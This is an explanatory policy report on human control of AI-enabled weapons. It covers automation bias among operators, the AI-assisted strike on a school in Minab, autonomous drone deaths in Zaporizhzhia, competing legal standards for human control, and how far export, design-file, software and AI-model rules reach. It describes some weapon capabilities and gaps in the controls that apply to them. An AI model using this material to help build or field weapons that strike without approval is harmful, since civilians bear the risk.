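It is less clear that training caused the difference. The cadets were already much better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice against 52 percent for the public. With two possible answers, 52 percent is barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools had become common. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove what made the cadets more careful.

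A second result from Kahn and colleagues is weak evidence that operators distrust good software. Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than bias. But the analysis counts every failure to switch answers as a rejection, and the number of rounds it covers is about what one would expect if it includes all the easy rounds with AI advice. Many participants counted as rejecting the advice had probably already given the right answer, so they had no reason to switch.

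A person who distrusts a machine can kill people by overruling it when it is right. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, and the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

Drone operators would probably defer to software more than the experiment's participants did. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas a drone operator usually sees the software's box first and may never form a separate opinion. A manufacturer could make the operator classify the vehicle before the software shows its answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that found this kind of independent checking to be among the most effective remedies. The extra step would also add seconds to every decision, so each swarm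 would need more operators.

Better software doesn't remove the problem and may make it worse. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. An operator who has seen the box be right 200 times stops looking closely. Total errors may still fall because the software makes fewer mistakes, but the operator catches a smaller share of them.

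### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children. The attack used large military missiles rather than cheap drones, but it has become the main example of an AI-assisted strike that went wrong even though a person reportedly made the final decision.

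The American military was using Maven, a system that combines satellite images and other data to help staff find targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, 20 people in one Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

How far Maven contributed to the strike is disputed. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the same Bloomberg investigation. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI, though Erfan's headline mentions only AI. Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence,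 Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026).

The claim that a human made the final decision rests on the opinion of David Petraeus, a retired general. He said in October that he believes this, based on how such strikes work, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Nobody has said publicly who approved the strike, what that person saw or how long they had.

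Palantir's denial and the officials' account could both be true. Software can work as designed and still present a school as a military site because the record it uses is outdated. A person who approves the target from the same record cannot notice the mistake, however long they look. The approval would have helped only if the person had also checked a new source, such as a recent image or someone who knew the town.

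The operator of a cheap drone may have one advantage over the officers who planned the Minab strike, because the drone's camera shows the target as it is now. An operator who sees children in a yard can refuse to strike. The operator loses this advantage if they approve a location from a map and the drone flies there without a link to the operator.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has responded by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That could help if the verifying AI works from different data than the first system, but the early record gives little reason for confidence. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia increased when AI-assisted targeting began there,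 and found no evidence that the technology reduced it. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase.

### Strikes that nobody approved

For years the standard example of an autonomous attack came from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that weapons including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, had attacked retreating fighters the year before. The panel described the weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and many news reports called this the first killing by an autonomous drone. The report is good evidence that the drone was in Libya but poor evidence of what it did there. The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 that had chosen its own target, and the maker's chief executive said the drone couldn't attack unless an operator pressed a button.

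The war in Ukraine has since produced better-documented cases. However, Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that both sides have used machine vision on a large scale only for terminal guidance.

In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test of fully autonomous drones. InternetUA's *Ukraine conducted a test in which fully autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers* (2026) relays his account from Ars Technica and New Scientist. Quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers there, and Kokhanovskyi concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them.

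This is a manufacturer's account of its own product, and its conclusion is based on bodies that other drones found afterwards, in a place where soldiers die from many causes. It is also unclear how the drones compared with human pilots. If the account is accurate, the software was set to attack anything it found in the area, so the safety of a medic or a civilian there depended entirely on where someone had drawn the boundary.

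The strongest evidence so far concerns a Russian drone that exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three people. Meduza reports that it was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The minicomputer inside, which Nvidia makes for civilian uses such as robotics, costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian experts say its unencrypted files contained images of the terrain and code showing the kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

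An operator had apparently sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was to pick out a propane tank by itself. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded short of the target, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

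Ruberry (2026) writes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. The missing antennas are strong evidence for part of that claim, since without them nobody could have approved a tank as the target or called off the attack during the flight. The evidence that the software chose the target comes from the code, because a drone without an antenna could also fly to a fixed point on a map. The investigators work for one side in the war, and the New York Times photographed the wreckage of two similar drones but did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

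The case is also harder to classify than the headlines suggest. If the target was the petrol station, a person chose it before launch, much as with a cruise missile, but if it was the tank, the software was supposed to choose it. A navigation failure on the way seems to have killed the three people. A rule requiring a person to approve each strike would have to specify how precisely that person must identify the target, or a seller could count choosing "that petrol station" as approval.

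More such cases are likely. Ukraine says Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems that select their own targets in Crimea. Future cases may be harder to prove. The missing antennas and unencrypted files helped investigators rule out a pilot, but a drone with an ordinary radio and a setting for autonomous attack would leave them much less evidence.

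## What existing rules mean by human control

A rule that made a person approve each strike would be stricter than the main official policies on autonomous weapons. Those policies mostly call for human judgement or control, and a commander can often exercise both before launch without having seen the target. Nuclear weapons are an exception. Michael Horowitz points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the US promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using these weapons.

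The example drone makes the standards easier to compare. Its approval version is unchanged, but in the autonomous version the user now picks "tanks" from the menu, marks an area on the map and gives the drone 30 minutes to find and hit one.

### The American directive

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, first issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgement" over the use of force, which Horowitz explains as an informed human decision before anyone uses force. His office wrote the 2023 update, so he knows what the drafters meant but also has a stake in defending it. Senior defence officials sometimes say that the directive requires a human in the loop, though that phrase does not appear in it.

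Horowitz illustrates the difference with the Phalanx, a gun that has protected American warships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly. If more missiles arrive than a person can track, the sailor can switch it to an automatic mode in which it picks its own targets. The human judgement is in the decision to switch modes. Horowitz applies the same reasoning to a future missile that searches for its target with computer vision after launch and cannot be recalled. In his view, there is enough human judgement because a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has launched the missile.

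By this reasoning the Pentagon could field the drone that searches for tanks, but that drone would have to pass more checks than the approval version. Both would go through testing and a legal review. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons twice, once before they enter the formal acquisition process and again before troops use them. Weapons that defend bases and ships are exempt from these extra reviews, as are non-lethal weapons. Neither exemption covers a drone that hunts tanks, so it would presumably need both approvals. They might be hard to get, since Horowitz thinks it is easier to show that an autonomous weapon works against ships or aircraft than in a cluttered setting on land.

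Horowitz would drop the "loop" language because it implies continuous oversight that even ordinary weapons don't have. Nobody supervises an artillery shell in flight. But a gun crew chooses where the shell will land, while someone who launches a drone to search for tanks chooses only the type of object and the area to search. The comparison with ordinary weapons is therefore weakest for the kind of drone that a human-in-the-loop condition would restrict.

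The directive also covers only what the Pentagon fields, and it does not limit research or prototypes. A company that sells drones to private customers could ignore it. Horowitz noted in May 2025 that the Trump administration could revise or replace the directive, but Sari (2026) still cites the January 2023 version.

### Meaningful human control and the Red Cross limits

Campaigners for a treaty prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be held meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they have such control over it. In an earlier statement, Stop Killer Robots (2025) linked the phrase to a rejection of "the automation of killing". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also uses the phrase in the title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), an appeal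 to governments published in November.

The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude token control, such as an operator who gets two seconds to approve each strike. It doesn't specify how much control is enough. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a paper by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, makes the idea more concrete by describing what kept older autonomous weapons under control. The user was close to the weapon, noticed when the surroundings changed and could switch the weapon off. The targets were also simple, such as a projectile in the sky, so the user could understand what might trigger the weapon.

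The tank search does badly on both counts. The user may be kilometres away with no view of the area, and a recognition model trained on thousands of pictures doesn't contain a simple rule for "tank" that the user could inspect.

The US government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control". According to Horowitz, it implies a level of supervision that many existing precision-guided weapons do not meet. That objection is fair if "meaningful" requires someone to watch the weapon until impact, but weaker if the user only has to understand what will trigger the weapon and what else is in the area, as a crew firing at a warship on the open sea often does.

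The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting others to objects that are military by nature. It also wants limits on where, for how long and at what scale they are used. Each of these limits makes it easier for the person who launches the weapon to foresee what it will do.

The ban on targeting people would not stop the drone from hitting a tank with a crew inside. The treaty wording that the ICRC proposed in August 2026 covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and weapons whose target profile otherwise represents people. The drone's target profile is the shape of a tank, so it represents an object, even though a hit will probably kill the crew.

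A tank meets the restriction on objects, since it is unlikely to become civilian within 30 minutes. Mistakes are still possible, because many towns in Ukraine and Russia display an old tank as a war memorial, and the software might not distinguish it from one in service.

Limits on place and duration keep the user's knowledge from going out of date. A bus travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 30 kilometres in half an hour, so a road that was empty at launch may be busy by the time the drone finds a tank. Limits on scale matter most when someone launches many drones, because a person who launches 100 single-use drones has authorised up to 100 strikes.

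The ICRC would probably accept the tank search on a battlefield that civilians had left, but object to it on the edge of a town. It would not require a person to approve the strike itself in either case.

### Five measures in the December 2025 draft

The draft of 18 December 2025 from the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the CCW GGE on LAWS) stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law. Under this wording, the amount of human judgement and control can vary, so a weapon used on the open sea might need less than one used in a city.

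In September 2025, Pakistan suggested how to separate judgement from control, a distinction the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 explains in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). Judgement means answering the legal questions of whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control is the power to act on the answers by starting the attack, stopping it, or changing its target or method. Setting the area and duration in advance also counts as control.

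An operator can exercise judgement without having control of the drone, and vice versa. An operator who approves a strike just before jamming cuts the link has used judgement but can no longer stop the drone. If the link works perfectly but the picture is unreadable, the operator has control but little basis for judgement.

The draft listed five measures that states "should" take to ensure both:

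- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethics. For the tank search, an officer would have to consider what the drone might hit before anyone launched it.
- Make sure that the people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of strikes. The tank search has all four limits if the user launches one single-use drone.
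- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including by learning as it goes. The drone could not decide to accept trucks because it had found no tanks.
- Make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself. Because the draft said "and/or", a timer that disarmed the drone after 30 minutes might be enough, even if the user had no radio link.
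- Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects. The drone would have to respect the boundary on the map, and the menu could not offer "cars".

An army could therefore run the tank search and follow all five measures. None of them requires a person to approve each strike, and the second presupposes that a weapon will make some strikes "autonomously". Someone who had downloaded the software could copy the timer and the boundary but would have no chain of command.

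Elsewhere, the draft asked states to train operators, give them understandable controls and reduce automation bias as far as possible. These steps would be at least as useful for the version that requires approval, where a person has to judge the software's suggestion within seconds. But they applied only to LAWS, which do not include drones that always wait for approval.

### The wording adopted in September 2026

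The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after a week in which several states pushed for changes. The final report replaces the December draft's "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment".

The order matters because "human" naturally covers both nouns in the earlier phrase, but covers only judgement in the later one. According to Hankyoreh 21, Portugal and Pakistan were among the states that wanted to keep the earlier order, because the new one could allow control without human involvement. Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked for "human" to be linked to both words. Hankyoreh 21 attributes the removal of "human control" to the United States and others.

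The change probably makes little difference for the tank search, because the user draws the boundary and sets the timer under either wording, and that already counts as human control by Pakistan's definition. The change could matter more for a weapon whose software sets its own limits. A government could call those limits "control" and say the human judgement came from the officer who approved the mission.

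The GGE also dropped some of the specific measures, which may matter more than the word order. Hankyoreh 21 reports that the final text no longer limits how many strikes a weapon can make autonomously, or prohibits it from materially changing its targets or mission without human approval. It is unclear when the second rule was dropped, but some version seems to have lasted until the final evening, because Türkiye was still commenting on a subparagraph about mission parameters hours before the adoption. The restriction to targets that are military by nature had disappeared earlier, and the ICRC asked for it back in its August paper.

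In a formal statement transcribed by the United Nations, Türkiye said it understood the text's references to control and human judgement to set no new legal standards. It also said that nobody should read them "as requiring constant direct human control" over a weapon at every phase of its use. This interpretation doesn't bind other governments, but it is plausible, since the December draft didn't require constant control either.

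Neither a human-in-the-loop condition nor the UN text requires constant human control. The approval version can fly to the area by itself and needs a person only to decide whether to strike. A government could therefore share Türkiye's reading and still restrict the sale of drones that strike without approval, but it couldn't claim that the UN text required this.

Russia leaves even more to individual states. A week after the adoption, it told a preparatory meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. By that standard, Russia could claim that choosing a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia before launch was sufficient control. At the same meeting, Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control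 of autonomous weapons and warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

The adopted text isn't binding, so it cannot settle this disagreement. France reminded the other delegations of this during the final week, calling the text a compilation of elements for a possible future instrument, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

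### The definition in paragraph 25

Paragraph 25 of the adopted report defines LAWS, the weapons that the rest of the text covers. A LAWS consists of at least one weapon and some technology "operating together" with it. The whole has to be "capable" of finding, choosing and attacking a target without an operator stepping in, and the attack must be lethal.

Before the adoption, the chair of the GGE put on record the group's understanding that a system's capabilities determine whether it is a LAWS, regardless of its intended purpose or main function, according to the United Nations transcript. A drone that can switch between requiring human approval and attacking autonomously is therefore a LAWS even if its owner never switches modes. A version built to require approval falls outside the definition only if it cannot attack without that approval. A drone that could do so after a small software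 change is harder to classify.

The chair also explained that people choose a "specific group of targets" only if they determine the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they give the system only a category and it works out which objects to attack, the system is still a LAWS. "Any tank in this area" is clearly a category. An operator who picks out a column of ten tanks on the screen has probably chosen a specific group, so a drone that can attack only such groups would seem to fall outside the definition.

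A release rule that used this distinction would let one approval cover the whole column, including any vehicle the operator could not see clearly. A rule requiring approval for each strike would have to be narrower than the UN definition on this point.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Sari criticises the definition. He first objects to the words "operating together". Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon, which he takes to mean necessary for it to work. A military weather station can send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the old wording left the station out. The chair said the new words mean the same thing. Sari doubts this because sensors, software and weapons in a network can work together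 in loose combinations that change from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance exactly what the weapon system consists of.

Sari also argues that the word "capable" widens the definition further. Read literally, the definition could cover a sensor or an analysis program because it might one day contribute to an autonomous strike. He doesn't think this breadth is necessarily a mistake, but it is unclear whether the GGE intended it.

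His criticism applies more strongly to rules on release than to rules on use. Before an attack, a commander can usually find out which sensors are connected to a weapon, but a company that sells a camera program for counting traffic doesn't know whether a customer will connect it to a drone. If a release rule copied paragraph 25 unchanged, the company might have to treat its traffic counter as part of a weapon.

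### Legal reviews of new weapons

Many states must also review new weapons before using them. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Stop Killer Robots (2026) stressed this obligation to the GGE because the draft listed reviews among the things states "should" do.

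A review of the tank search would have to establish how often the software mistakes a lorry for a tank, whether it does so more often in snow or at dusk, and whether the drone stays inside its boundary. The reviewers might approve it only for open country. For the version in which an operator approves the attack, they would also have to check whether the operator's screen shows enough to support a decision. Either version could pass, because Article 36 does not require a human in the loop.

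The duty has large gaps. It binds only states that have joined the protocol, and neither Türkiye nor the United States has. The Pentagon's own directive does require a legal review, however. States carry out the reviews themselves, and the December draft only encouraged them to share their practices voluntarily. An armed group that prints a drone has no review process, and a company that sells to private customers doesn't need one unless national law requires it.

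Software updates are also a problem, because a state might review a drone in March and then in June install a new recognition model that confuses different vehicles. The December draft called for states to review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Hankyoreh 21 reports that this clause is missing from the final text. States could still decide that an updated drone is a new weapon under Article 36, but the adopted report puts less pressure on them to do so.

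### The two drones compared

The table rates the two versions against each standard. The ratings for meaningful human control are the least certain, because its supporters and opponents disagree about what it requires.

| Standard | Drone that waits for approval | Drone sent to strike any tank in an area for 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Meets it | Fails |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Allowed after testing and legal review | Allowed if it also passes two senior reviews |
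| Meaningful human control | Probably meets it if the operator has enough time and a clear picture | Probably fails |
| ICRC limits | Do not apply, because a person selects the target | Could meet them where there are no civilians |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Outside the definition | Could meet all five measures if an army runs it |
| UN text, September 2026 | Outside the definition unless it can also strike without approval | Could meet it, with fewer specific limits |
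| Russia's position | For each state to decide | For each state to decide |
| Article 36 review | Could pass | Could pass, perhaps only for certain places |

The strict standard is the only one a seller can clearly apply before the sale, by testing whether the drone can strike without approval. Most of the other standards depend on where the buyer will fly the drone, who will be nearby and whether a trained commander is in charge, which a seller usually can't know.

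A manufacturer could still build in the 30-minute timer, the boundary and a target list that leaves out people. A government could require these features alongside human approval, or instead of it for uses such as shooting down incoming drones. These features would do less than human approval to protect civilians from a careless or malicious buyer, who could draw the boundary around a town.

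## Where release can be restricted: drones, design files, software and AI models

A company that released every part of the example drone would face four separate bodies of law. Export licensing covers the finished aircraft. The closest rules for its design files are state laws on printed guns. Export controls and free-speech law both apply to its software, and the AI model inside it is subject to its supplier's terms. Almost none of these rules depend on whether a person approves the strike. The clearest exception is a contract term that one AI company insisted on, and the dispute over it reached two federal courts in 2026.

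### Finished drones and their parts

Two groups of governments coordinate many of the export rules on drones. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which dates from 1987, tries to slow the spread of missiles and other craft that could carry weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and civilian goods that have military uses. Neither binds companies directly. Member governments write the shared lists of controlled items into their own licensing laws, and exporters have to ask their own government for permission.

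Most of the entries for drones work by thresholds:

| Export list | What triggers it | Small drones |
|---|---|---|
| MTCR, strict tier | A range of 300 km with a payload of 500 kg | Far below it |
| MTCR, lower tier | A range of 300 km with any payload | Below it, except for long-range attack drones |
| Wassenaar, civilian goods | Flight beyond the operator's sight for an hour, or for 30 minutes if the drone can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 km/h | FPV drones are usually below it; some camera drones may not be |
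| Wassenaar, munitions | Special design or modification for military use | Covered at any size |

MTCR members are supposed to start from a "strong presumption to deny" sales of items in the regime's strict tier, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. An ordinary FPV drone, whose battery lasts only minutes, falls far short of that tier and usually falls below the Wassenaar threshold for civilian goods too.

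Drones designed as weapons are different, because the munitions list covers them whatever their size. The United States, for example, requires a State Department licence to export any armed drone. The gap in export control is therefore mainly ordinary drones that somebody arms later, which is how the armed groups in the Sahel got almost all of theirs.

Both versions of the example drone are weapons by design, so both would need an arms export licence. Officials have no reason under the lists to treat the two differently, and none under the UN text of September 2026, because the GGE dropped its clause on transfers. But licensing authorities usually have wide discretion and can attach conditions, so a government that wanted to require a human in the loop for exports of armed drones might not need a new law.

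American policy has been moving towards easier drone exports. The United States has been asking its MTCR partners to relax the guidelines for some drones since 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). In September 2025 it changed its own interpretation of the guidelines instead. The National Law Review reports that the State Department used to treat exports of large drones like missile exports and now reviews them much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft.

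This change has little direct effect on drones that cost a few hundred dollars, but the reasons for it matter more. Supporters argued that strict rules were handing sales to foreign manufacturers. An unnamed official told Reuters that the United States would become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". If only one country adopted a human-in-the-loop condition, its drone makers would make the same complaint.

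China has more influence over cheap drones because one Chinese company makes most of the world's consumer models. China belongs to neither the MTCR nor the Wassenaar Arrangement and has its own control list. Since September 2024, a commerce ministry notice has also barred exporters from shipping unlisted civilian drones if they know, or should know, that the buyer wants them for military purposes, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. This rule covers small drones that the thresholds miss, but it depends on what the exporter knows, and a dealer who ships ten camera drones to an electronics shop usually doesn't know who will fly them.

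Domestic rules mostly bind the person flying the drone. Section 363 of the US FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 prohibits operating a drone that carries a dangerous weapon unless the aviation regulator has authorised it, with fines of up to $25,000. The EU's rules for everyday drone flights prohibit carrying dangerous goods or dropping anything. Neither has an exception for a pilot who approves each strike. A human-in-the-loop condition for private customers would be looser than these bans, so a government that adopted one would have to say that the bans still apply.

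A human-in-the-loop requirement is hardest to apply to parts. A motor, or a civilian minicomputer like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drone, can be used in drones with or without a human in the loop, so a rule on parts can only be based on who is buying them and why.

### Design files

The closest existing rules on printable weapon designs are for guns. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to send people in the state digital instructions for printing a gun or gun component, unless the recipient is a registered or licensed manufacturer. The state also made it a crime for anyone except these manufacturers to print one. The law applies to publishers outside New Jersey if they send files to someone in the state.

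Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for a single-shot plastic pistol and for parts of AR-15 rifles, challenged the law together with a gun-rights group. In the meantime, the company has begun screening visitors to its website and excludes people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence and everyone outside the United States.

The challengers argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects all computer code because all code is speech. On 12 February 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, rejected that argument in an opinion reproduced in Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026). The court held that the First Amendment does not protect code that only performs a function and has no expressive purpose, use or intent. The judges borrowed the comparison that robbing a bank may be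 the most instructive way to teach someone how to do it, but is still not protected speech.

To decide whether a particular file is speech, a court now has to look at what *Is Code Protected Speech?*, an article in a University of Richmond law journal, describes as a new five-factor test:

- what kind of code it is, such as source code that people can read or object code meant for machines;
- how people use it in practice;
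- who is communicating through it, and with whom (or with what);
- what purpose it serves;
- what it communicates, if anything.

In the case of the example drone, a file that can go straight to a printer to make the frame looks mostly functional. An annotated design that an engineer publishes for other engineers to criticise looks much more like speech, even if someone could print the same frame from it.

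In its opinion, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case because the complaint didn't give enough detail about what the files express, and the challengers had turned down an earlier chance to add it. The judges never decided whether these files are speech. The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* describes the decision the same way. Some accounts make the ruling sound broader than it was. Everytown Law, which supports gun regulation in the courts, announced that the Third Circuit had found "no constitutional barrier" to regulating the distribution of such files.

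In April, the Third Circuit declined to rehear the case, and Defense Distributed then petitioned the Supreme Court. New Jersey's law stays in force in the meantime.

Older rulings from other courts gave code more protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which concerned export rules on encryption, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit also accepted that code can be speech but upheld a law against distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did.

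The *Corley* reasoning would favour a narrow rule aimed at one function, such as a ban on publishing software that lets a drone strike without approval. A court would be much more likely to strike down a ban on publishing anything about autonomous drones, because it would also cover textbooks and academic papers.

New Jersey's law covers only firearms, receivers, magazines and firearm components, so it doesn't apply to drones. A legislature could add drones to the list but would struggle to define which files to ban, because a drone frame, unlike a receiver, has many uses outside weapons.

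Lawmakers have also tried to move the duty from the publisher of a design to the manufacturer of the printer. In early 2026, proposals in New York, California and Washington State would have required manufacturers to include software that recognises gun parts and blocks their printing. This is technically difficult even for guns, because printers work from a list of movement instructions called G-code, and weapon parts are hard to identify from such a list. Veillon (2026), in *From Filament to Firepower*, notes that fewer than a thousand characters can encode a complex component. Drone parts would be even harder to recognise, because many of them are plain arms and brackets, and software that blocked them would also block many shelving parts and toys.

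Veillon, who writes about armed groups rather than American crime, thinks governments should stop expecting to prevent access and instead try to make it slower and less reliable. Lawsuits can help. California's cases against two gun-design groups, the Gatalog Foundation and CTRLPew, may scatter designers and make it harder for them to settle on one well-tested design. Veillon also recommends controlling physical supplies such as primers and propellants. For armed drones, the equivalents are explosives and commercial electronics.

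### Software

The US Commerce Department's export rules generally don't apply to published software, meaning unclassified code that the public can get and share without restriction. Wassenaar's list of civilian goods has a similar exemption. These exemptions protect research and open-source programming, and licensing the export of a file would achieve little when people in every country can already get it.

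However, the exemption is awkward because a firm may need a licence to sell a controlled autopilot program to one foreign customer, while someone who posts a comparable program for the whole world may not need one.

Governments can remove particular files from the exemption, as the United States has done for guns. Since 2020 its rules have controlled printer-ready firearm files even if they are already online. The State Department's separate arms rules also cover software made specifically for weapons, and the department used those rules in 2013 to make Defense Distributed take its files down. Publishing the autonomous version might therefore not free the company in the drone example from export control. A hobbyist who publishes a program for holding a drone level in the wind faces much less legal risk.

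People who didn't think of themselves as making weapons contributed a good deal to open-source autopilots. *When your invention becomes a weapon*, an episode of the podcast *Should This Exist?*, describes how Chris Anderson, then the editor of Wired, and his children used a Lego robotics kit to build an autopilot for a model plane in 2007. Anderson put it online. He remembers a commenter warning him almost immediately that autopilots were subject to export control and that sharing one across borders required paperwork. Anderson thought a rule that treated Lego as a weapon was badly out of date, and he carried on.

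The community Anderson founded, DIY Drones, soon had tens of thousands of people sharing electronic designs and code. Members used their drones to count cattle and cranes' nests. Years later, Anderson saw pictures in the New York Times of drones that Islamic State had used in Syria and recognised the type. He assumes the group used his community's code or designs, or copied them, but he doesn't know what software the drones ran. He says his company, 3DR, never sold to Islamic State and that its drones probably passed through several ordinary buyers and eBay before reaching Syria.

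DIY Drones warned in its terms of service that it would report unsafe or illegal behaviour. Anderson says it did so many times, typically when a question on the forum suggested that someone was planning an attack. This safeguard can't catch someone who downloads the code without asking for help.

Anderson argues that developers should tell the authorities what is possible and accept whatever rules follow, but should not censor themselves. When the interviewer, Caterina Fake, objected that elected officials often seem not to understand the technology, he agreed this was a flaw in his argument. The flaw is serious for cheap drones, because a program may have been online for years before a legislature understands it and votes on it.

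O'Reilly's *Who, me?*, a reply to an essay by Anderson about killer drones, disputes his worry that nobody can sensibly regulate swarming software because it is basically mathematics. The reply points out that, by the same reasoning, aviation authorities could be said to regulate the physics of airflow. Governments can regulate what a technology is used for, even if the people who most need regulating are the least willing to obey.

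According to the reply's paraphrase, Anderson also worries that he has no idea how to write code that can't run amok. A human-in-the-loop condition requires something much simpler, a step in the program that waits for approval. But after release, anyone who has the source code can try to remove that step.

The reply proposes developing such technology in public, where many people can find faults and prepare defences, though it concedes that the argument is weaker than hoped. Openness probably does help people find faults. For example, a bug that makes a drone confuse a bus with a troop carrier is easier to find if hundreds of people can read the code. But openness does nothing to stop a user who wants the drone to strike by itself.

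An open-source project could adopt a licence that forbids strikes without human approval, but it would no longer count as open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept licences that restrict what people may use a program for. Earlier versions would also still be available on the old terms.

### AI models

Models that recognise vehicles in camera images are small, and many are free to download. Export proposals have tended not to cover such models. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled the most advanced AI models but exempted those their developers had published, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

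China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Drone makers abroad could therefore apparently still use a free recognition model from a Chinese laboratory.

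AI companies can impose stricter limits by contract. The best-documented attempt is by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but refused to drop these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

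Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons more on grounds of reliability than of principle. Its chief executive gave the company's reasons on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he argued that today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the necessary oversight doesn't exist yet. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making such systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

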